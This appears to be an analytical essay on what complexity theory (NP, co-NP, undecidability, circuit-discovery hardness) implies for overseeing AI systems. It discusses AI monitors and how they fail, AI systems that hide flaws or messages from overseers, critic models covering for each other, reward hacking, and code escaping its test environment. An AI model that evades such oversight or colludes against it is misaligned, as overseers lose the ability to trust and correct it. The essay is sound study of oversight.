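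An instance of Young's problem has a list of ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and a list of constraints on which meanings can go together. An interpretation assigns one meaning to every term. The instance also contains the statement that at least one interpretation of the instance satisfies all the constraints. The correct output is "yes" if that statement is true.

Young's proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with three variables per clause. Here is how it works on a formula with two clauses:

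> (x or not y or z) and (not x or y or not z)

1. Turn each variable into an ambiguous term. Young uses bare symbols, but suppose that x becomes "harm", y becomes "user" and z becomes "private".
2. Give each term two meanings, one for true and one for false. Here the broad meaning of each word stands for true and the narrow meaning for false. "Harm", for instance, might include financial loss or only physical injury.
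3. Turn each clause into a constraint. The first clause becomes "'harm' is broad, or 'user' is narrow, or 'private' is broad". The second becomes "'harm' is narrow, or 'user' is broad, or 'private' is narrow".
4. Add the statement that some interpretation satisfies both constraints.

The formula is true when x and y are true and z is false. The constraints likewise hold when "harm" and "user" are broad and "private" is narrow, so the statement in step 4 is true. For any formula, each choice of values that satisfies it gives an interpretation that satisfies the constraints, and vice versa. The translation is fast, so a fast algorithm for Young's problem would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Young's problem is in NP because an interpretation that satisfies the constraints is a certificate.

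The proof is correct, and the reduction goes in the right direction, but the formal version is missing an input. Young set out to ask whether an AI system can verify that it has interpreted its rules correctly. Such a system already has a particular interpretation, which should be part of the input. The system could then test that interpretation against each constraint in turn. Young's own proof that the problem is in NP shows that this takes time proportional to the number of terms and constraints. The hard problem is deciding whether any acceptable interpretation exists, and that is mainly a question for whoever writes the rules.

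The output isn't quite what an overseer wants either, because an interpretation can satisfy every constraint and still be wrong. Young gives an example with three principles:

- "Be helpful" means either giving users what they request or serving their best interests.
- "Be honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Protect privacy" means either not sharing data externally or not recording conversations.

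Young adds two constraints. A system that gives users what they request needs a record of the conversation, and a system that corrects misconceptions has to serve users' best interests. Five of the eight interpretations satisfy both constraints, but no principle has the same meaning in all five. The answer to Young's problem is therefore "yes", but the constraints don't determine what the system's developers meant by "helpful".

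Young recognises this and defines a stricter problem, semantic uniqueness, which is to decide whether a valid interpretation exists and whether all valid interpretations agree on the terms that matter for safety. If they don't agree, the system should stop or ask a person. This problem is closer to what an overseer needs to solve, and Young conjectures that it is even harder than deciding existence alone. Young starts with existence on the grounds that it is the logically prior question and that any stricter check is at least as hard.

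The lower bound on difficulty also depends on whether ambiguous words behave like the variables in a 3-SAT formula. Young answers the objection that words have more than two meanings by pointing out that several two-way choices can encode any number of meanings. Young expects the problem to be at least as hard when meanings vary continuously, but allowing a continuous range can make a problem easier, as it does for linear inequalities.

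The constraints are a bigger obstacle. 3-SAT is hard because its clauses can tie any three variables together in any combination, and rule-writers have little reason to produce constraints like the ones in step 3. In Young's example of three principles, each constraint links only two terms. Problems of that kind are instances of 2-SAT, which computers can solve in polynomial time however many terms there are. So the exponential number of interpretations, which Young gives as one source of the difficulty, is not enough to make the problem hard. Young advises developers to write modular principles with little overlap, or rules whose consequences a program can follow one step at a time. This advice is sensible, and it works because real rules need not resemble arbitrary 3-SAT formulas.

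Young also proposes a rule of thumb: a system that responds quickly to complex rules can't have verified its interpretation completely. This doesn't follow from a worst-case theorem. A rulebook with 30 ambiguous terms has about a billion interpretations. An ordinary computer can check all of them, and a good solver would rarely need to.

Young defends worst-case analysis on the grounds that attackers look for the worst case, as people do when they use convoluted prompts to get round a model's safeguards. That is a good reason not to rely on average performance. But the developer writes the constitution, so an attacker can choose only the prompt, and Young gives no example of an attack that works by posing a hard satisfiability problem. The theorem is more useful to a developer who wants to check a very long rulebook for contradictions, because a fast algorithm for Young's problem would change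 what that developer does.

### Alignment as agreement between agents

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models alignment as a conversation that ends when people and AI systems agree. The final version is *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026). The model extends Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem about rational people who share a prior, meaning they assigned the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. If their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Aaronson showed in 2005 that two such people can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that doesn't depend on the number of possible states of the world. People and AI systems may well start from different priors, so Nayebi doesn't assume a shared one.

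The model has these parts:

- There are N agents, some of them people and some AI systems, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy.
- Each objective has a set of D possible states of the world and a function f that gives every state a score from 0 to 1.
- Each agent has its own prior and its own evidence, which rules out some states.
- The agents send messages, such as their current estimates of f, and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule.

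The agents agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two agents' estimates differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, the two estimates must be within 0.05 of each other with probability above 99%.

Nayebi proves several bounds, up to constant factors, on how much communication this takes. The parameter ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are.

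| Setting | Communication needed |
|---|---|
| Any method of communicating | At least MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| "Smooth" methods, which leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than their priors were | At least MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Methods that first build a shared prior in a standard way, with each bit shifting beliefs only gradually | At least MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Nayebi's own method, for agents with unlimited computing power | At most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

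The last row comes from a two-stage method. An agent's evidence divides the D states into groups whose members the agent can't tell apart, and new information splits those groups. Each agent can have at most D − 1 splits, so there are fewer than ND in total. Until the agents agree, at least one split happens every N or so messages, so the first stage takes about N²D messages for each objective. The agents can then construct a shared prior and finish with a version of Aaronson's method, which takes about N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages for one objective. With M objectives, each has a failure allowance of only δ/M, so the total for this stage grows by a factor of M³.

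Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The bound for arbitrary methods supports this only if M, the number of objectives, is enormous. With 100 objectives, 10 agents and an ε of 0.001, the bound is about 100,000 bits, ignoring the constant, or a few pages of text. With a million objectives and a thousand agents, it is a little over a terabyte, which fits on one hard disk. Nayebi gets an exponential bound by supposing there might be a separate objective for each state of the world, but we cannot determine by a theorem whether people's values are that numerous and unrelated.

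The factor N² also deserves some caution. The proof in the 2025 version requires agents to learn each other's private numbers, and Nayebi adds up the communication for every pair, even though one broadcast could serve many pairs at once.

The bound that includes D is more worrying, because D can be huge. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states. But this bound covers only one family of methods, and it depends on D times ν. Nayebi notes that AI systems that learn mostly from human writing may have priors close to people's, which would make ν small.

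For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi calculates a number of steps far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, even with two agents, a shared prior and a very loose standard of agreement. This is an upper bound for one method, so that method may be slow, but a faster one may exist. Nayebi does prove a lower bound for methods that prepare by drawing random samples of possible states. When two priors differ only on an extremely rare state, such methods may need a number of samples exponential in D. Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people intended, is "globally inevitable". That conclusion also requires assuming that the system will find the states the samples missed and gain something by exploiting them.

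Nayebi defends the model as a best case. The agents are perfectly rational, they cooperate, and in the basic version they have unlimited computing power and communicate without noise. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi said that anything inefficient under these conditions should be avoided in practice. Leaving out an adversary does not weaken a hardness result. But only the agents are ideal. The lower bounds show that agreement is inefficient for some functions and priors, and the ones that arise in practice may be much easier. The model also requires every pair of agents to agree, including pairs of AI systems, although people may only need each system to agree with them.

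Agreement on an objective also leaves out much of what people want from alignment. Two agents can agree and both be wrong. If an engineer and an AI system each rate a bridge's safety at 0.9, they agree even when the bridge is about to collapse. The criterion is also met equally well whether the system moved towards the person's view or talked the person into its own. Nayebi chose a relative standard of safety because there is no accepted absolute one, and argues that the person has every reason to cooperate, since f is something the person already prefers.

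That reply assumes that f exists and that people can evaluate it. When Nayebi limits the agents' computing power, each agent can still look up f for any state, which amounts to treating human judgement as an oracle. The first check is about where such a function would come from. For the shopper choosing a refrigerator, or officials judging a housing policy, evaluating f is most of the difficulty.

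Agents can also meet the criterion while disagreeing about a rare disaster. If δ is 1%, they may disagree completely about a situation that arises once in a thousand cases. Nayebi's framework can handle this with objectives designed for extreme events, but somebody has to identify those events and choose the objectives.

Finally, a system can agree with people about an objective without pursuing it. Nayebi points out that f can represent which action is best, so that the agents agree about what to do. But they would still only agree on an estimate, and a system that correctly estimates which action people would prefer may take a different one. Conversely, a system that reliably stops when told to could be safer than one that agrees with its overseers about a thousand objectives. Largely for this reason, Nayebi recommends looking for small sets of objectives, and has proposed one for corrigibility,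 the disposition to accept correction and shutdown. The lower bounds are a good argument for that strategy but a weaker one for Nayebi's broader claim to have found limits to "alignment itself", because developers who took the advice would avoid most of the difficulty.

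## Is checking easier than doing? What P and NP say about oversight

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. He wanted AI systems to do most alignment research while people concentrated on evaluating it. Wentworth doubts that checking is generally easy, but says in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that this plan would make "total sense" if it were.

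Leike's first piece of evidence is that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. The rest comes from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play, and customers can compare smartphones they could not build. Reviewers for the machine learning conference NeurIPS spend about 12 hours in total on a paper that took over 1,000 hours to write, and committees still agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and real committees that agree may have missed the same flaw.

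### What P ≠ NP would imply

If P ≠ NP, then satisfiability and every other NP-complete problem have certificates that are easy to check but that no polynomial-time algorithm always finds. The conjecture doesn't specify how much more than polynomial time finding them takes. There is a limit, though, because if checking a certificate takes T steps, trying every certificate takes at most about 2ᵀ steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) mentions an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that the new satisfiability algorithm lowers this limit for every such problem, to an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than T.

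P ≠ NP implies nothing about problems that have no short certificates. NP is by definition the class of problems whose yes-answers are easy to check, so it is circular to cite NP as evidence that checking is easy. Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) restates the lesson of P ≠ NP as "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". Anyone applying the conjecture to an oversight task first has to show that the task has short certificates.

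### The program that halts

Wentworth's post also gives a counterexample in which generation is trivial but verification is impossible. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, but no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

If a program halts, the log of its run up to the final step is a certificate of sorts. But no algorithm can calculate from a program's text how long that log might be, so a checker who has waited a year for the program to stop doesn't know whether to wait another year.

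Several commenters objected that the two tasks don't match, because the programmer has to write only one program and can choose which, whereas the verifier has to handle any program. One commenter noted that "generate" normally means finding a solution to a given problem, while in Wentworth's example it means finding a problem that has a given solution.

The objection is fair, but an overseer is partly in the verifier's position, because the AI system chooses what to submit. The overseer doesn't need a method that works on every program, but it does have a problem if the AI can easily produce a dangerous output that is hard to recognise as such.

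### Rejecting whatever is unclear

Christiano answered that the overseer can send back anything unclear. Suppose the overseer asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and halts only if it finds one. The overseer can say "try again" without settling whether the axioms are consistent. Christiano's simpler example is a customer who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and a philosophical account of "tall", but the customer can ask for a taller pile.

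This makes the overseer's job much easier, because it now needs only a test that accepts no bad programs and enough good ones. For halting, one commenter suggested checking that the program has no loops or recursive calls, which guarantees that it halts. Another commenter pointed out that many websites do something similar when they let users write in a simple format such as Markdown, because harmless HTML, the code behind web pages, is possible to write but hard to recognise.

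The overseer must do without everything the test rejects, which for the no-loops test includes most useful software. Leike imagines an AI that writes efficient code relying on its intuition that some number is prime, but can't give evidence for it. The overseer has to throw the code away even if the number is prime. Leike thinks alignment research could tolerate a fairly large loss of this kind because it doesn't have to compete with less careful systems in a market.

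Wentworth replied that verification is likely to be hard when there is an adversary, even an implicit one. An adversary would look for cases that fool both the overseer and the overseer's test, so the overseer would see nothing unclear to reject. Whether this defeats Christiano's answer depends on the test. If the test accepts only programs without loops or recursion, no programmer can get a program that fails to halt past it, but one could get such a program past a reviewer who accepts whatever seems obviously to halt.

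They also disagreed about how reliable the overseer has to be. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss problems. If missing a problem were punishable by death, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching bad work.

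Suppose spot checks catch 10% of flawed submissions. A system that submits 20 flawed pieces of work has an 88% chance of being caught at least once, which is enough to expose a dishonest contractor. But on average, 18 of the 20 will get through. That may be acceptable for research papers, which other people will read and correct, but not if a single flaw could let an AI system escape human control.

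### Asking the producer for a proof

Other commenters thought the real mistake in the halting example was that the program's author did not support the claim that it halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, but checking a formal proof that it does is easy. An overseer could therefore demand a proof with every program and reject any program whose proof is missing or too hard to check.

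Mathematicians already work this way with AI-generated proofs, such as that of the Riemann hypothesis. In a smaller example, *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, 2026) gives a Lean proof of about 35,000 lines that a certain kind of algorithm for finding prime factors exists. A reader has to check only the 13 lines that state the theorem.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that P and NP are classes of decision problems, not of proof systems. In one particular proof system, finding proofs may well be easier than checking them. But checking can't be the harder task if one fixes the decision problem and allows any proof system that is sound and complete, meaning that all yes-instances have proofs and no others do. Her argument is short:

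1. Let A be an algorithm that finds a proof in some system whenever one exists, and otherwise outputs "nope".
2. Define a second system in which every proof is blank.
3. To check a blank proof, run A on the instance and accept if A finds a proof in the original system.

Checking in the second system is then no harder than finding proofs in the first. Kosoy notes that this is just the trivial fact that P is contained in NP. The substantial claim in P ≠ NP is that, for some problems, checking is tractable in some proof system but finding a proof is intractable in every system.

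Kosoy is right about the mathematics, and the halting example doesn't contradict her, because no algorithm A exists for that problem. But in step 3 the checker redoes the producer's work. An overseer who could run A would not need the AI, so knowing that checking is "no harder than generation" helps little when generation is beyond human ability.

Proofs also require a precise statement to prove. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three properties that a verifier should have: its verdicts should track the truth, it should take much less work than generating an answer, and a system trained to exploit it should not be able to get false claims approved. According to the paper, verifiers with all three exist only in formally grounded domains, such as proof checking, program execution and games with fixed rules.

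### Semiprimes

One commenter suggested semiprimes as a better example than halting. A semiprime is a product of exactly two primes, and it is easy to make one by multiplying, for example, 101 × 103 = 10,403. Someone who sees only 10,403 can find its factors by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, until they reach the 26th prime, 101. The number 12,673 looks similar but is not a semiprime, because it equals 19 × 23 × 29.

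The gap grows quickly with the size of the primes. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, considers two primes of 1,000 digits each. A computer can find such primes by testing random numbers, since about one in 2,300 numbers of that length is prime. Multiplying them by the school method takes about a million single-digit multiplications, but recovering them from the 2,000-digit product is practically impossible. Nobody knows a general way to recognise semiprimes without finding their factors.

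The record for factoring a number of this kind stood at 270 digits in September 2026. An Anthropic engineer reached it by using Claude to coordinate computing capacity, not by finding a new algorithm (Newsroom America, *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears as Mathematicians Ask What*, 2026). Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judges that ordinary computers still can't factor the 617-digit numbers commonly used for encryption. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, reported that the unpublished AI result behind the rumours of a factoring breakthrough was a quantum algorithm for a different family of problems. Factoring could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP, because nobody has shown that it is NP-complete.

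The two prime factors of a semiprime are a certificate that it is one. A checker multiplies them, compares the product with the given number, and runs a fast test to confirm that each factor is prime. No-answers also have certificates. For example, the prime factors 19, 23 and 29 prove that 12,673 is not a semiprime. This is why Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, places factoring in both NP and co-NP.

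An AI system can easily compute the product, but an overseer who receives only the product will find it very hard to check. If the system also hands over the factors, checking is easy. Overseers should therefore ask for this kind of record while the work is being done, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

Some things that are easier to make than to recognise have no such record. Leike's exceptions to his principle include an encrypted picture of a dog and a handwritten signature. The encryption key would settle whether the data contains a dog, but a signature comes with nothing comparable.

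### Three tasks called "verification"

Much of the dispute comes from using "verification" for tasks with different logical forms. A bank reviewing new payment software might face all of these:

| Task | Logical form | Question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a flaw | There is an input that makes the program misbehave, and here it is | Does a transfer of −£100 take money from the recipient? |
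| Ruling out flaws | For every input, the program behaves correctly | Is it impossible to move money without permission? |
| Judging a plan against opponents | There is a move for us such that, for every reply, there is a further move for us, and so on | Will the system stay secure as attackers adapt and engineers respond? |

Confirming a flaw in a program resembles checking a certificate for an NP problem if the input that triggers the flaw is short, the program runs quickly and the reviewer can recognise misbehaviour. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people reviewing a whole codebase will miss subtle bugs, but that they can much more easily tell whether a possible bug is real if a second AI model points to it.

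Christiano relied on the same point in his exchange with Wentworth. He agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere and the defender has to search everywhere. But he argued that once someone finds the flaw, others can usually confirm it easily, and that AI systems can find it. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out.

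Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking at obfuscated C code contests and at juries. He takes the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often cannot follow one lawyer's correct criticism of another. Another commenter objected that jurors may instead misunderstand the legal criteria or ignore them.

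Christiano replied that difficulty comes in degrees, so one can look for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can also demonstrate it independently by attacking the system. He had looked at some entries to the underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

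Christiano has the better argument about software that people can safely run, although a few contest entries by human programmers are limited evidence about what a more capable AI could hide. Wentworth's point is stronger where no demonstration is possible. If a critic says that a housing policy will cause a shortage in 20 years, officials can't run the policy to find out. Leike raises a similar worry about code that reviewers must judge before running it because it might break out of its test environment. He suggests that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

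**Ruling out flaws** is like a co-NP problem. One bad input proves that the answer is no, but a yes answer is a claim about every input. If the payment software takes a single 64-bit number as input, trying every value at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A commenter gave the example of checking that a plan contains no hidden message. Seeing the plan doesn't make this easy, even when it contains no message.

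Having an AI point out flaws doesn't turn this into the easier task. Another commenter described a loop in which the AI reports a problem, people fix it, and the AI looks again. When the reports stop, someone has to decide whether the work is sound. Suppose 20% of submissions have a serious flaw, and the critic never raises a false alarm. If the critic reports 90% of flaws, a submission that passes without a report still has a 2.4% chance of being flawed. If it reports only 30%, the chance is 15%. If it reports none because it is covering for the author, the chance is still 20%. The reviewer could confirm any reported flaw equally easily in all three cases, so being able to confirm reports doesn't help the reviewer tell which case applies.

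Whether the absence of flaws always has a short certificate depends on whether NP equals co-NP, which P ≠ NP doesn't settle. But particular programs can come with short proofs of correctness, especially if their authors wrote them with a proof in mind. Christiano's advice to reject unclear work is most useful here, because it gives authors a reason to write programs that way.

**Judging a plan against opponents** adds more alternations of "there is" and "for every". With no fixed limit on the number of turns, such questions can be as hard as any in PSPACE. According to one commenter, this category includes deciding whether a sequence of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world.

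How a critic can refute a plan depends on whether the AI submits all of it or only the first step. If the opponent has ten options at each of six turns, a complete plan has to cover a million sequences of opposing moves. It may be far too long to read, but a critic can refute it by giving one sequence that defeats it. If the AI submits only the first step, there is little to read, but one bad sequence no longer refutes it, because the AI could say that it would have responded differently. The critic would need a strategy that defeats every possible continuation.

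The number of alternations limits how hard a question can be, but it doesn't prove that the question is hard. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of problems that a fast randomised algorithm decides with a tiny chance of error. For any such problem, the answer is yes exactly when there is a list of strings such that, for every further string y, the algorithm accepts on at least one of the random sequences formed by combining y with a string from the list. Running the algorithm once will almost certainly give the right answer, so nobody has to go through every y, as checking a proposed list seems to require.

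### When the argument applies

The argument from easy checking works well when the producer can supply something short that settles the question, and the overseer can reject work that lacks it and still have enough useful work left. AI-written mathematics in Lean meets these conditions, as does a bug report with an input that reproduces the bug.

Leike's main application was alignment research, a mixed case because it includes formal proofs and repeatable experiments but also conceptual arguments. He admits that his examples don't prove that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. But he argues that if it isn't, human researchers are in trouble too, because nobody could recognise a good solution when a colleague found one. This gives us a reason to hope that evaluation is easier, but it doesn't show that it is.

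Several signs suggest that the argument doesn't apply to a task:

- The reviewer has to confirm a claim containing "no", "never" or "whatever happens", and the only support is that nobody has found a counterexample.
- Checking takes the same skill as doing. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve is the right model of some growth process. It argues that a plausible error can be harder to catch than to avoid.
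- Buyers of similar work already get poor quality. Leike mentions nutritional supplements, which often lack the ingredients on the label because customers would need laboratory equipment to find out.
- The producer gets many attempts at an imperfect check. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a checker whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality picked the best of 4,096 candidates, and achieved only half the improvement that a perfect checker would have. The errors in that simulation were random, and a producer that sought them out could do more damage.
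- The overseer can't reject the work, because a deadline is close or a competitor will use it anyway.

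## What undecidability and NP-hardness prove about AI systems

The argument from easy checking is an optimistic use of complexity theory, but people also use the theory to argue that something is impossible. Some argue that nobody can ever verify that an AI system is safe, because the question is undecidable. Others argue that AI systems can't become very dangerous, because the problems they would have to solve are NP-hard. Both arguments start from correct theorems about infinite families of instances but tend to go wrong when applied to particular machines.

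### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if that property is non-trivial and concerns what the program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. What a program computes is the output it gives for each input, regardless of how its text is written. Returning the correct change for every purchase is one such property. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to being under 100 lines long, because that depends on the program's text, and anyone can check it by counting the lines.

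The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose someone has a checker for the correct-change property and wants to know whether a program T halts on input I.

1. Take a till program Q that does return the correct change.
2. Write a new program N. Given a purchase, N first runs T on I, throws away the result, and then runs Q on the purchase.
3. If T halts on I, N always gets as far as Q, so N has the property. If T runs forever, N never returns any change, so N lacks it.
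4. Give the text of N to the checker. Its answer reveals whether T halts on I.

No algorithm can decide this for every T and I, so the checker can't exist. The same construction works for any property that a program with no output lacks. If such a program has the property, Q should instead be a program that lacks it, and the rest of the proof is the same.

### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use this construction to argue that people could not contain an AI far more intelligent than themselves. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether program R would harm people if run on D, a description of the state of the world. A second function, Control, blocks R if Harm returns "true" and lets it run otherwise.

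The proof that Harm can't exist uses a program HaltHarm(T, I), which runs T on I and then calls HarmHumans(), which harms people and takes a finite time. Running T by itself harms nobody, because the proof assumes that T has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I, so anyone who could compute Harm could solve the halting problem.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* concludes that no single algorithm can solve "an arbitrary instance" of the containment problem. The Max Planck Society's press release about the result, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, leaves out the word "arbitrary" and says the finding means that no single algorithm can determine "whether an AI would produce harm to the world".

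The proof works for any definition of harm, so it doesn't matter that nobody can write HarmHumans(), but this also means the proof has very little to do with harm. If HarmHumans() were an instruction to play a chime, the proof would show that no algorithm can determine, for every phone app, whether the app will ever play a chime. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly note that nobody can prove that launching an app won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war, but people use their phones every day and are confident for practical purposes that this won't happen. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligent system. They may well be right, but computability theory gives no reason to think so, since the theorem applies equally to phone apps and superintelligent systems.

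### One method for all programs, or a proof for one

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. The response compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have also proved that an operating system's code is correct.

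An example from Alfonseca and colleagues supports this reply better than it supports their own case. A busy beaver is a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) that leaves more symbols on its tape before halting than any other machine with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. When the paper came out, about 40 five-state machines were unresolved because nobody had proved that they run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases, proving that a machine found in 1989, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state busy beaver. Undecidability did not prevent this proof, and implies only that people will need new methods as the machines get larger.

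Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection that real systems are particular programs. They assume that a superintelligent system could simulate any Turing machine, and that the world could present it with any input. HaltHarm is one fixed program, yet its behaviour is undecidable once its input can be anything, so pointing out that engineers only care about one program at a time isn't enough to answer the argument.

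CSER answers that engineers could build a very capable system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. This answer fits current AI agents poorly, because they routinely write and run code. But a system that can run any program can still be provably unable to take certain actions. For example, a web browser runs whatever JavaScript a page contains, and JavaScript can simulate any Turing machine. If the browser's sandbox is correct, no page can read the files on the user's disk, whatever it computes.

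The proof also depends on Control having to predict, before R starts, whether R will cause harm. A monitor that watches R run has a much easier job, because it can let T run indefinitely and stop the program if it reaches HarmHumans(). This prevents the harm without ever blocking a harmless program. But real harm is not a single labelled instruction. An AI system might send a thousand ordinary emails that together persuade somebody to do something terrible, and a monitor that judged them one at a time would let them all through. This is a serious problem for monitor design, but it comes from the difficulty of defining and foreseeing harm, and it would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

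Undecidability also doesn't force an overseer to accept wrong verdicts, because a checker can answer "don't know". Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, people would have to live with a small but positive error rate, but the no-loops test from the previous section never accepts a program that runs forever. It does reject many programs that halt. An overseer who asks for proofs can accept more of these, and the theorem doesn't limit how many useful programs can have such a proof.

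### When training produced the program

CSER's advice to write programs that are easy to verify assumes that a person writes them, but training produces a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until the network scores well. The result has no specification, comments or proof. Alfonseca and colleagues mention machine learning as a reason future systems' behaviour will be harder to predict.

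Any precise question about a language model's response to prompts of up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) is decidable, because the model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it produces and someone could in principle try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ such prompts, so the search is hopeless in practice. The obstacle is therefore running time rather than undecidability, and there may be shortcuts that avoid trying every prompt. An agent that can use tools and run for months is closer to the general case of an arbitrary program. But every real computer has finite memory, so whether a program on it halts is still decidable in principle, though possibly only after an astronomically long calculation.

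In practice, an overseer who rejected every program that arrived without a proof would have to reject essentially all current AI systems. The overseer can instead require proofs for the parts that people design. For example, a bank might let a neural network propose payments but send each proposal through a 200-line program that refuses any payment above £500 or to an unfamiliar account. Engineers could prove that this program enforces both rules whatever the network proposes, though this would not prove that the payments it allows are sensible.

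The other option is to look inside the network and work out what it is doing.

### How hard is it to find a circuit in a neural network?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, often by looking for circuits, small groups of neurons that account for some behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) expressed many versions of this search as computational problems. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks in which each neuron adds up weighted signals from the layer before. Multi-layer perceptrons also form part of every transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

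Most of the problems have a local version, about a network's behaviour on one or more given inputs, and a global version, about its behaviour on every possible input.

| Query | Given inputs | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: find at most u neurons that reproduce the network's output without the rest | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation: find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
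| Clamping: find at most u neurons that change the output when fixed at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: find at most k neurons that, when given their activity from a run on another input, make the network produce that run's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit: find at most k neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard |
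| Quasi-minimal circuit: find a sufficient circuit of any size and one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time | Open |
| Quasi-minimal patching: the same for patching | Polynomial time | Open |
| Gnostic neurons: find at least k neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another | Polynomial time | Open |

Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems of the form "there is a circuit such that, for every input, it matches the network". Theorists believe that it contains problems harder than any in NP. The two entries for sufficient circuits therefore distinguish matching the network on a set of test inputs from matching it on every input. Someone who has a small circuit can quickly check it on a hundred test inputs, but checking it on every input means ruling out every exception. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit seems to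 explain a network's behaviour on the test data and then fails on other data.

The difficulty remains even when the networks are shallow or approximate solutions are allowed, at least in the senses of approximation Adolfi and colleagues considered. For the first five queries in the table, they show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a solution within a fixed number of neurons of the best one, or within whatever percentage of it the user chooses. They also rule out several kinds of randomised algorithm. These results don't by themselves exclude an efficient algorithm that always finds a circuit within a fixed factor of the smallest possible size, for example twice that size.

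The quasi-minimal query is easy because it requires much less. One can start with the whole network, which reproduces its own output, and remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons present just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and that circuit needs the last neuron removed. It may still contain thousands of neurons that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues observe that automated circuit discovery, a widely used method, works similarly by discarding components whose removal has little effect. They suggest this is why the method finds interesting circuits but often not the smallest or most faithful ones.

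Checking robustness is also feasible if the set of neurons is small. Twenty suspect neurons have about a million subsets, and a computer can try removing each one on a given input.

How much this matters for oversight depends on which query the overseer needs answered. An overseer checking whether a network is deceiving its users doesn't particularly need the smallest circuit, so the hardness of finding it may not hinder them much. They do need to know how the network behaves on untested inputs, which requires global queries, and those are harder. Even a perfect answer to a global query would only identify neurons, and someone would still have to decide whether what those neurons compute is deception.

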